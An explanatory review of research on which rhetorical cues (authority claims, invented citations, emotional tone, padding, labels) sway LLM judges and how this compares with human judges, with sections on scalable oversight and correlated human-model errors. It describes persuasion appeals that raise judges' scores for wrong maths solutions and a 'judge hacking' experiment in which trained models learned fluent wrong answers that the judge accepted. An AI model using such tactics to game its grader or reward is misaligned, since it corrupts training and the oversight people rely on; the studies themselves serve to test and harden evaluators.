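# Which Rhetorical Tactics Sway LLM Judges, and How That Compares with Human Judges

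## What an LLM judge is and how its susceptibility is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores an answer or chooses the better of two. The answers usually come from other language models. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because open-ended questions have no answer key for a simpler program to check against. A cue is a feature of wording or presentation that can change the verdict without changing whether the answer is correct, such as citations of authorities, a confident tone, appeals to the reader's feelings or great length. Jurors, peer reviewers and ordinary readers encounter the same cues, and psychologists studied their effects on people for decades before language models existed.

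Aristotle distinguished three means of persuasion: ethos, the speaker's credibility; pathos, the audience's emotion; and logos, the argument itself. A citation or a confident tone works through ethos, a plea for sympathy through pathos, and a plausible explanation of a wrong answer through logos. Length and formatting don't fit neatly into any of the three, since a long answer may look diligent (ethos) or well argued (logos).

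### How a judge works

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the method and gave it its first systematic study in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their standard prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The question and the answers follow these instructions. The judge writes a short explanation and then a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. The prompt also tells the judge not to let length affect the verdict, which is in tension with giving credit for detail.

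In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, typically from 1 to 10. Comparison picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and the order of the answers can sway the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. To address this, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the verdicts agreed. Single-answer grading avoids the order problem, but its scores may bunch together. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which most of a model's ratings of research papers were 6 or 7.

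Either format can include a reference answer, a solution for the judge to compare against. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, each pair in both orders. With the standard prompt, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 cases. The count fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had produced separately. Some of these were elementary problems that GPT-4 could solve when asked on their own, but the wrong answers it was judging had misled it. The sample is small, but the steep drop suggests that a judge without a reference answer is more easily swayed by features of an answer other than its correctness.

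Developers' main uses of LLM judges now include grading open-ended answers on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and scoring answers during training. In training, the model being trained, called the policy, produces answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm uses the scores as rewards to adjust the policy towards whatever scored well. A reward model, which developers train on human preferences to output a score, often fills the same role as the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a policy may then learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of giving better answers.

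The remaining use is oversight, which so far has been proposed more than practiced. Scalable oversight methods supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly. Some proposals split a hard task into parts that a person or a weaker model can check. In another proposal, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether such proposals work for research tasks that lack clear success criteria, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no known documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

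### The perturbation test and its measures

In a perturbation test, the experimenter adds or removes one cue, keeps the content fixed, and compares the judge's verdicts on the two versions. This separates the cue's effect from the answer's quality, since a judge that prefers a long answer to a short one may do so because the long answer is better. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the test formally. A prompt $P = (I, Q, R_1, R_2)$ consists of an instruction, a question and two answers, of which $R_1$ is known to be better. A function $g$ alters one part, for instance by attaching an invented book citation to $R_2$, which gives $\hat{P} = (I, Q, R_1, g(R_2))$. If the judge's verdicts on $P$ and $\hat{P}$ differ, the citation has swayed the judge.

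In a hypothetical test of susceptibility, an LLM judge scores each of ten wrong answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counts as accepting the answer. The experimenter then adds the sentence "an expert checked this" to each answer and has the judge score them again.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the sentence | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
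| Score with the sentence | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The average score rises from 4.0 to 5.0, so the score shift, the average change in score when the cue is added, is +1.0. The judge now accepts F, G, H and I and rejects J. These five reversals make the flip rate, the share of verdicts that reverse, 50%. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, rises from 10% to 40%. This 30-point rise is smaller than the flip rate because the reversal on J adds to the flip rate but lowers the false-positive rate.

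The score shift also registers changes that leave the verdict the same, as with answer C, and such changes are common. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of text. For four of their cues, on 19 to 24% of prompts, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 but its verdict stayed the same. The verdict flipped about as often. A benchmark that only counts wins would miss these shifts, but they would still affect a training process that uses the probability as a reward.

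One point on a ten-point scale means little if scores vary widely and a lot if they barely vary. Cohen's $d$ corrects for this by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from its average:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{with}} - M_{\text{without}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

In the example, the pooled standard deviation is 1.29, so $d = 0.77$. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Because $d$ has no units, we can use it to roughly compare an effect on a model's scores with an effect on, say, the damages that mock jurors award.

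Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges after allowing for luck. Two judges who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 and human graders, mostly graduate students, picked the same answer in 85% of comparisons without ties, while two humans did so in 81%. Against their chance baseline of 50%, that works out at a kappa of roughly 0.70 for GPT-4 with a human and 0.62 for two humans. These figures did much to make LLM judges respectable. They cannot settle whether the judges resist cues, though, because a model and a person who fall for the same cue also agree.

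Several design choices affect the result of a perturbation test, including how to handle noise. Many judges sometimes change their verdict when they receive the same prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the flips caused by repetition alone. If one of the ten verdicts above had flipped on repetition, the effect attributed to the cue would be 40 percentage points instead of 50. By raw flip rate, the typical typed decision model looked more robust than the typical LLM judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests, but after the subtraction it did so in only three.

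The result also depends on which answer contains the cue. Ye and colleagues added citations to the worse answer, which can mislead a judge that favors citations, but a judge that distrusts them would still choose the better answer and appear robust. That distrust causes errors when the citations are in the better answer, so Lukassen and colleagues tested both placements.

Another design keeps the answers the same and swaps the labels attached to them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) told judges that one answer dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the dates. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 than when it was dated 1950. This is a net figure, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o never mentioned the date in its written reasons. Across all labels, the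 six judges mentioned the label in about 10% of cases on factual questions and 2% on creative writing, so reading a judge's explanations is a poor substitute for testing it.

### How researchers study human judges

In a mock-jury experiment, participants decide a simulated case, and the experimenter varies one feature of it, such as an expert witness's credentials, between randomly formed groups. Reader experiments do the same with articles, essays or advice. Both closely resemble the perturbation test. The main difference is that people remember a case they have just decided, so they cannot decide it afresh with one sentence added. Experimenters therefore usually compare two groups, which yields a difference between averages (often as Cohen's $d$) but no flip rate for individuals. Field data, such as court decisions or peer reviewers' scores, come from people with real responsibility, but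 nobody holds the content fixed, so a confident witness may also be the one who knows more.

The standard explanation of when cues sway people is the dual-process account, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in one form and Shelly Chaiken in another. In Petty and Cacioppo's version, people follow a central route to persuasion when they weigh the arguments and a peripheral route when they rely on cues such as the source's expertise. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, calls the careful mode systematic and the quick one heuristic. Weighing arguments takes effort, and people who lack either the motivation or the ability to do it rely on simple rules instead. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, give examples such as "experts know best", "a longer argument is a stronger one" and "what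 most people believe is correct". On their account, people stop thinking once they feel as confident as the situation requires.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested the idea in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recorded proposal that all final-year students should sit a comprehensive exam. Half the students believed the exam might start the following year, and the other half believed it might start in ten years, when it could no longer affect them. Half heard strong arguments, with statistics and data, and half heard weak ones that relied on opinion and anecdote. The proposal was attributed to either a commission led by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. Every version contained eight arguments, because the number of arguments can itself act as a cue. Petty and colleagues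 raised this as a weakness of Chaiken's earlier experiment, which had compared six arguments with two.

When the exam was ten years away, students' agreement depended on who made the arguments. Weak arguments produced a score of +0.25 on a standardised scale of agreement when they came from the commission, and −0.64 when they came from the high school class. When the exam was close, agreement depended on the quality of the arguments. Strong arguments produced scores of about +0.6 from either source, and weak ones produced scores below zero from both.

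*Persuasive Communication of Risk Information* (Verplanken, 1991) later found the same pattern in a field experiment with adults on the risks of burning coal for electricity. Credible sources had an advantage only among people less inclined to think the message through. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that persuasion works through a single route rather than two processes, but the finding that stakes change how much a cue matters does not depend on whether they are right.

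Mock-jury experiments may overstate the power of cues in court, because a mock juror's verdict has no consequences for anyone. Chaiken names real jurors' verdicts as a case where the consequences for others should make people careful. Petty and colleagues suspected a similar distortion in their own field, where researchers had long preferred topics that hardly affected their participants. Ability matters as well as motivation, however, since even a conscientious juror who cannot follow the statistics has to rely on cues.

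### When reacting to a cue is an error

Relying on a cue is often reasonable. Chaiken describes heuristics as rules that people form from experience. For example, experts are usually right, so trusting them saves effort but leads to some mistakes. Whether a judge is wrong to react to a cue depends on whether the cue appears more often in good answers than in bad ones.

Suppose half of all answers to a set of questions are correct, and 40% of the correct answers cite a source but only 20% of the wrong ones do. An answer with a citation then has a two-in-three chance of being correct, so a judge that knows nothing else should raise its estimate from 50% to 67%. If an experimenter instead attaches invented citations to answers regardless of their quality, the citations are equally common among correct and wrong answers, and the judge should not change its estimate. A real citation can be evidence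 for a claim, especially if the judge can look it up and confirm that it supports the claim, but an invented one is at most evidence that the author makes things up.

The same habit can thus raise a judge's accuracy on one set of answers and lower it on another. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows this for models that judge answers about images and tend to prefer the more informative answer. In the original data, that preference favored the wrong answer in 32% of cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the preference favored the wrong answer in half the cases, the same judges' accuracy fell to just above chance.

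A perturbation test shows that a judge reacts to a cue, but showing that the reaction is a mistake takes a further argument. That argument is easy to make for answer order, since swapping two answers improves neither. It is harder to make for citations. The judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested tended to disfavor answers with citations, but all the citations were fake and some were implausible, so this may have been sound judgment. The researchers say that only a test with real sources could settle the question. Tone is difficult for a different reason: a model that rewrites an answer in an angry or fearful voice may also make it less clear, and a judge should reward clarity.

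How well a cue indicates quality also depends on who writes the answers. A person who gives a reference has usually had to find it, but a language model can generate a plausible one with almost no computation. If the model is trained using a judge's scores as its reward, a cue that was once decent evidence of quality can spread to good and bad answers alike.

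## Three views of how machine and human judges compare

Whether findings about human judges carry over to LLM judges depends on why a cue sways a model. The literature suggests three answers, called here shared weaknesses, different weaknesses, and content over cues. These are reconstructions, not established schools of thought, and several of the papers below contain evidence for more than one.

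### Shared weaknesses

An LLM learns in two main stages, and human judgement influences both. In pretraining, it learns to predict a vast body of mostly human text, whose writers defer to experts and treat footnotes as a sign of care. In finetuning, developers adjust it further, often with a reward model trained on people's preferences. If those people liked confident answers, the reward model will probably score them higher.

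Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined human preference data from the AI developer Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a regression to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's existing beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6%. In a separate test, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

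Pretraining may shape a model's biases more than finetuning does. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) finetuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's finetuning data and measured 32 cognitive biases. One was the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same finetuning data. If that holds for LLM judges, better preference data would remove only part of their bias. But the models were small, and they inherited biases inconsistently. After its original finetuning, OLMo showed the reverse of two human biases that T5 showed in the usual direction.

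If models have inherited human shortcuts, the psychology of persuasion should predict what sways them. It has had some success: *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) took seven tactics from Aristotle and persuasion research and found that they raised LLM judges' scores for wrong maths solutions. The dual-process account also predicts that cues matter most when the judge can't assess the argument itself. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong maths answers once it had a solution to compare them with. The account's other factor is motivation, which has no obvious counterpart in a model, since a model does not get bored and has no stake in the verdict.

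Attempts at persuasion may also backfire with LLMs as they do with humans. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had LLMs play jurors in criminal cases and varied the defendant's background and courtroom statement. Emotional statements could hurt the defendant, as they can with human jurors, who may take them as a sign of guilt. The simulated jurors were also more lenient towards defendants from backgrounds like their own. However, a model playing a juror may be reproducing descriptions of juries from its training data, which is different from being swayed while grading an answer.

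### Different weaknesses

Models learn from what people write, which doesn't always include what influenced them. The law professor Eric Posner made this argument about courts in a 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He argued that models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, without the motives behind it. A judge who felt sorry for a defendant will usually still justify the ruling by precedent, so a model trained on that ruling learns little about the judge's sympathy. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) found that GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy in a simulated appeal, while federal judges had done the opposite. In another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a case, human judges were inconsistent and made occasional errors, while the models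 applied the rules without error.

Models and people may also reach the same verdict by different methods. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with human evaluators on tasks that included rating the credibility of hundreds of news sites. According to Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, the models' ratings resembled the experts' but relied on keywords and word associations. Researchers writing in Scientific American report that, when judging headlines, people justified their verdicts by outside facts and experience, while models cited patterns in the language. A model's justification is weak evidence of how it reached its verdict, as Marioriyad and colleagues showed with date labels that affected verdicts but went unmentioned. But if models do rely on wording and people on outside knowledge, they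 will disagree whenever a falsehood is worded like reliable reporting.

More direct evidence suggests that models notice different things than people do. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that 18 models ranked as most important in 120 web documents with those that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, two readers who each marked 14 had about 4 in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had almost 9 in common. After correction for sentence position and length, the typical pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did. No model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did. There is no right answer to which sentences are important, so the study measured shared taste rather than shared error. On persuasion, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like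 Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found that models gave less weight to emotion and more to credibility than users of a Reddit debating forum did.

On this account, models overreact to the surface markers of a reliable text and underreact to sympathy, novelty and conviction, so findings about jurors are a poor guide to how an LLM judge will behave. But people also differ from one another. In the war-crimes experiment, law students behaved more like GPT-4o than like the federal judges. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models in legal roles should be compared with senior lawyers and judges, whereas most existing studies used non-experts, typically paid survey respondents.

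### Content over cues

Cues may be a minor problem for capable judges. Most of the score increases that Hwang and colleagues measured were a few percent. The sentence "an expert checked this" could follow any answer, so it gives the judge no particular reason to believe this one. A specific wrong argument does give a reason, because the judge can follow its steps, and most of them may be true. A judge that checks an answer by following its reasoning will accept the error unless it catches the bad step. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary explanations misled judges about as much as deliberately persuasive ones.

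The danger grows when a judge's approval becomes the reward in training. A developer can remove flattery or fake endorsements with a simple filter, but filtering out fluent wrong reasoning requires knowing which reasoning is wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems and rewarded them when a judge without a reference answer rated their solutions correct. In one pairing, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The wrong answers it accepted were fluent solutions, including one that was correct up to the final sum but gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

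Larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Late in training, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99% of the smallest policy's wrong answers, while judges from the same family with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters accepted 86% and 47%. The models were small and the subject left little room for rhetoric, so these results don't show that a stronger policy would avoid flattery.

The effect of labels is the hardest evidence to reconcile with this view, since a label adds no argument. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers shifted verdicts by up to 18 percentage points. Perhaps labels matter mainly as tiebreakers between nearly equal answers. If so, their effect should shrink when one answer is clearly better, and as judges get better at telling answers apart.

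### What each view predicts

The table gives the expected effect of each feature on a judge's approval when the correctness of the answer stays the same.

| Feature | Shared weaknesses | Different weaknesses | Content over cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Raises approval in models and people | Raises it more in models | A bare claim of expertise does little |
| Citations | Raise approval in both, even if invented | Raise it more in models | Do little unless they support a specific argument |
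| Confident tone | Raises approval in both | Sways people, hardly sways models | Does little |
| Emotion | Sways both, and can backfire with both | Sways people, hardly sways models | Does little |
| Length | Raises approval in both | Raises it more in models | Padding does little, added argument does a lot |

The judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested tended to mark down answers with fake citations, a result that neither of the first two columns in the citations row predicts.

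### Shared and independent errors

The views also differ on what a human reviewer adds to a model judge. Suppose that each of them accepts 20% of wrong answers, and that an answer passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, 4% of wrong answers get through. If $p$ is the error rate of each judge and $\phi$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that gets through is

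$$P(\text{both accept}) = p^2 + \phi\,p(1-p).$$

At $\phi = 0.41$ the share is 10.6%, and at $\phi = 0.60$ it is 13.6%. At $\phi = 1$ the two judges make identical errors, so the second adds no information.

The two middle values come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected human and model judgements on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and cases of deception. The correlation was 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between a model and a committee of three people. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and the committees on 62.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right on 78.0%.

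Nobody has found a way to know whether to trust the human or the model on a given question. Shi and colleagues tried 260 setups that used confidence to choose between the two answers. On average, even the best rule for each setup did slightly worse than relying only on the more accurate source. Showing people the model's suggestions did not help either. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, while committees that saw Sonnet's candidate answers were right 20.6% of the time. The comparison was not randomised, but it is a reason to collect the human verdict before revealing the model's.

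Adding more models is cheaper than adding people, but *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) points out that the accuracy gain guaranteed by Condorcet's jury theorem depends on uncorrelated errors. Fifteen independent judges who are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question reach a correct majority 99.6% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. Weak models outvoting the best one may explain some of the shortfall, but models that missed a question also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

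This overlap seems to grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, and that errors overlap even more between models that share a developer or base architecture. A panel of the strongest judges may therefore offer less protection than its size suggests.

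Even the combination of one person and one model is harder to exploit than it looks. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse a person who wants to improve an estimate of some quantity $\theta$ with a model's help but does not know how accurate the model is. Let $H$ be the person's own estimate, $\delta$ the lowest covariance between the model's estimate and the truth that the person considers possible, and $\gamma$ the highest covariance between the two errors. Some rule that uses the model is certain to beat the person's best unaided estimate if and only if

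$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(H \mid \theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(H)}.$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. The more the errors overlap, the more accurate the model or the noisier the person must be to meet the condition. Negatively correlated errors always meet it. If the person does know the model's accuracy, the condition no longer applies, and any information the person lacked will help. It is therefore useful to test the judge and the reviewer together on cases with known answers.

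Byun and Wilder found that human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 in forecasts of real events and 0.22 in predictions of social science results. Some of the 0.96 correlation would appear among any sensible forecasters, because they are all wrong when an unlikely event happens. The same caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people.

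These figures don't show how often people and models fall for the same persuasive answer, because none of the experiments varied the rhetoric. If people and models share weaknesses, their errors will overlap most on answers written to persuade, and a correlation measured on ordinary items will overstate how safe it is to rely on a human reviewer. If their weaknesses differ, a person can catch what the model misses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) defends human review of AI-written software on these grounds, noting that small alterations which reliably defeat machine classifiers affect human observers only under severe time limits, and much less even then. If content matters more than cues, overlap depends on how hard the answer is to check. A subtle error in a long proof can get past both a person and a model even if they have no psychology in common, and a second judge of either kind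 helps only if it can find the error.

### Where the views part

Emotion and confident tone are the best tests of whether LLM and human judges share weaknesses, because on one view they should sway both and on another they should sway only people. Authority, citations and length are less informative because they should raise approval on both views. The views differ only on how much, which is difficult to compare across experiments with different materials and scales. The comparison also depends on which people are chosen, since a model that differs from federal judges may closely resemble law students.

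An experimenter can test whether content outweighs cues by attaching either a bare cue or a specific wrong argument to the same answer and comparing the effects on weak and strong judges. If bare cues sway the strongest judges as much as wrong arguments do, that view is wrong. For oversight, the most useful experiment would give people and models the same persuasive wrong answers and count how many both accept.

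## Experiments that test many tactics at once

To rank cues, researchers need to test several of them with the same judges and the same answers. Four studies allow some version of this comparison, but their rankings conflict. In one, for example, an expert's endorsement raises scores, while in another a citation makes an answer much more likely to lose. Much of the conflict arises because the studies used different judges, put the cues in different places, and differed in whether judges scored one answer or compared two.

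### Appeals added to wrong answers

Hwang and colleagues tested the simplest manipulation, which is to add a sentence or two to a wrong answer asking for a better mark. They took up to 100 questions from each of six maths benchmarks, ranging from elementary arithmetic to university statistics. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors in the arithmetic, logic or notation, and human annotators checked that the reasoning in each could be followed. Fourteen judges, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and open models from the Qwen and Llama families, scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without the added text.

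The researchers wrote five versions of each of seven techniques. The table covers the four judges for which they counted successes: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each judge was tested on six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases per technique. The last column averages the score changes across all of them, including decreases.

| Technique | Claim added to the solution | Cases with a higher score | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all cases |
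|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The author made an effort, which should count | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Consistency | The judge has approved similar reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Identity | The solution reflects the judge's own values | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge has the expertise to see its merits | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
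| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The author worked under difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

The average rise among successes leaves out the failures, so it makes every technique look effective. Over all 24 cases, pity and a claimed majority lowered scores on average. The success counts include any rise, even one of 0.1%, so a technique that did nothing would still succeed in about 12 cases by chance. Flattery's 16 successes are therefore weak evidence that it works, while reciprocity's 23 and consistency's 22 are much harder to explain by chance.

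Even the strongest effect, a 3.2% rise, adds only about a tenth of a point to a typical score of 3.5. The scores before any persuasion are more worrying. The four judges' average scores for these wrong solutions ranged from 2.6 to 4.4 out of 5. Some of that may be fair credit for a sound method with a slip in it, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an average of 4.4 to the wrong solutions for one set of school maths problems.

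The same tactic could also raise one judge's scores and lower another's. Claiming that an expert had checked the solution raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores by an average of 4.6% and the Qwen models' scores by about 1%, but lowered GPT-4o's by about 1%. Claiming majority agreement lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six benchmarks, by 4.5% on average. Only consistency and reciprocity raised all four judges' average scores. Larger judges were not reliably harder to sway.

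Hwang and colleagues classify appeals to consistency and to the majority as logos, or appeals to logic, though neither gives a reason to believe the solution. The consistency appeal is closer to a false memory, because the judge has no record of past assessments and cannot check the claim.

Combining two techniques raised scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. With the smaller Qwen model, consistency alone raised scores by an average of 2.4% and identity alone by 1.5%, but the combination raised them by 7.8%. Tests of single techniques may therefore understate how much an author could raise scores by combining them.

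The same judge also compared pairs of solutions to 100 questions. Without persuasion, solution A won 36% of comparisons, solution B won 41%, and the rest were ties. When A included a claim that it was consistent with the judge's past verdicts, its share rose to 42% while B's hardly changed, so nearly all of A's gain came from ties. This fits the idea that a bare cue works mainly as a tiebreaker, although 100 questions and one judge are too few to establish this.

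### Praise and warnings

Those seven techniques were all meant to raise a score. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven cues, each in a favorable and an unfavorable version. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks covering maths, science, common sense and social reasoning, and had six models write the answers. They then made 14 altered versions of each answer, 63,000 in total. Seven judges, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1, scored answers from 1 to 10. The main prompt told them to be strict and to give 7 or more only to exceptional answers.

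Unfavorable cues lowered the judges' scores much more than favorable cues raised them. GPT-4.1's average score rose by 0.02 with favorable cues, which is indistinguishable from zero, and fell by 0.36 with unfavorable ones. The other six judges' scores rose by 0.07 to 0.24 and fell by 0.55 to 0.94. Across all seven judges, the drops were 0.35 to 0.65 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small to medium.

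These small average rises overstate the effect of favorable cues, because they leave out two favorable cues that lowered scores. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, including those two reduces the average rise from about 0.24 to 0.07. The table shows the changes for that judge, which gave the unaltered answers an average score of 5.84.

| Cue | Favorable version | Change | Unfavorable version | Change |
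|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Note that most reviewers rated the answer highly | −0.46 | Note that few did | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | Note that an LGBTQ+ advocate wrote it | −0.19 | Note that a known extremist wrote it | −0.94 |
| Authority | An invented academic citation | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks and a note that no cited source supports the claims | −0.79 |
| Length | Slightly longer wording | +0.16 | Shorter wording | −0.60 |
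| Revision | Note that the answer was carefully revised | +0.77 | Note that it is raw AI output nobody has reviewed | −0.57 |
| Prestige | The label "GPT-4" | +0.01 | The label "GPT-2" | −0.38 |
| Tone | More scholarly wording | +0.17 | Scornful, emotional wording | −0.07 |

Xu and colleagues compare the asymmetry to negativity bias, people's tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. The asymmetry can't be due only to good answers' scores having no room to rise, because it appeared with both prompts they used to check this. GPT-4.1's average score was about 8.5 with the lenient prompt and 5.3 with the other.

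The possibility that the unfavorable cues were simply stronger is harder to rule out. The unfavorable authority cue was an explicit complaint that the claims lacked support, not just a missing citation. The favorable cue was a single reference, with no indication of how well the source supported the answer. A judge that can't verify the claims might reasonably take the complaint more seriously. The cues about the author's identity were also unequal, since "known extremist" is a stronger description than "advocate".

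Human ratings address part of this objection. For six of the seven cues (all but prestige), three computer science graduate students compared each of 250 altered answers with the original. On a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality, the averages for accuracy, logic, completeness and overall quality fell between 2.94 and 3.04. This is good evidence that the alterations did not damage the answers, but weaker evidence that people would have ignored the notes, because the raters saw both versions and could tell that the underlying answer was the same. The LLM judges saw one version at a time, and a person who saw only the version with the complaint might also have marked it down. A fair comparison would need separate groups of people to score each version.

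The paper's formal description of the task includes both the question and the answer, but the scoring prompts it prints contain only the answer. If the judges did not see the question, they had less to assess and more reason to rely on a note.

The effect of a cue also depended on the subject. The complaint about missing sources lowered an answer's score by 1.25 points on biomedical questions but by 0.41 on school maths. A note saying that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered the score by 2.46 points on common-sense questions and 1.21 on school maths. Results from maths alone, such as those of Hwang and colleagues, may therefore understate how much some cues matter in other subjects.

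This asymmetry can do harm, even though a model that is trying to score well has no reason to attach a complaint to its own answer. Some of the unfavorable notes resemble honest disclosures, such as admitting that nobody has reviewed the answer or that no source supports a claim. If a judge marks down answers for these admissions and its scores serve as a training reward, training will discourage the admissions. The penalty also matters wherever someone else, such as a rival or an earlier reviewer, can attach a note.

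### Cues on the better answer

Ye and colleagues (2024) tested six judges on CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), a benchmark of twelve biases, and found that the judges favored answers with citations. Their tests mostly missed the damage that penalties can do. In a comparison, a penalty for a cue can do as much damage as a bonus, but only when the cue is on the better answer.

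Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of the twelve tests in October 2026 and added three of their own. Besides the typed decision models, they tested seven ordinary LLM judges. Two of these, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were among CALM's original judges. The other five were 2026 models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

The rerun also corrected two problems in CALM's released data. The better answer always came first, so a judge that picked the first answer regardless of quality would have looked accurate. Most of the invented citations belonged to other questions, apparently because of a mix-up. The rerun shuffled the order, used new citations, and added citations and padding to each answer in turn.

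The table gives the number of verdicts out of 100 that each cue changed, minus the changes that occur when a judge receives the same prompt twice. The last column gives the median for the five 2026 judges.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 17 | 30 | 35 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 14 |
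| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Answers in swapped order | 37 | 21 | 3 |
| Strong model's name on the worse answer, weak one's on the better | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 1 |

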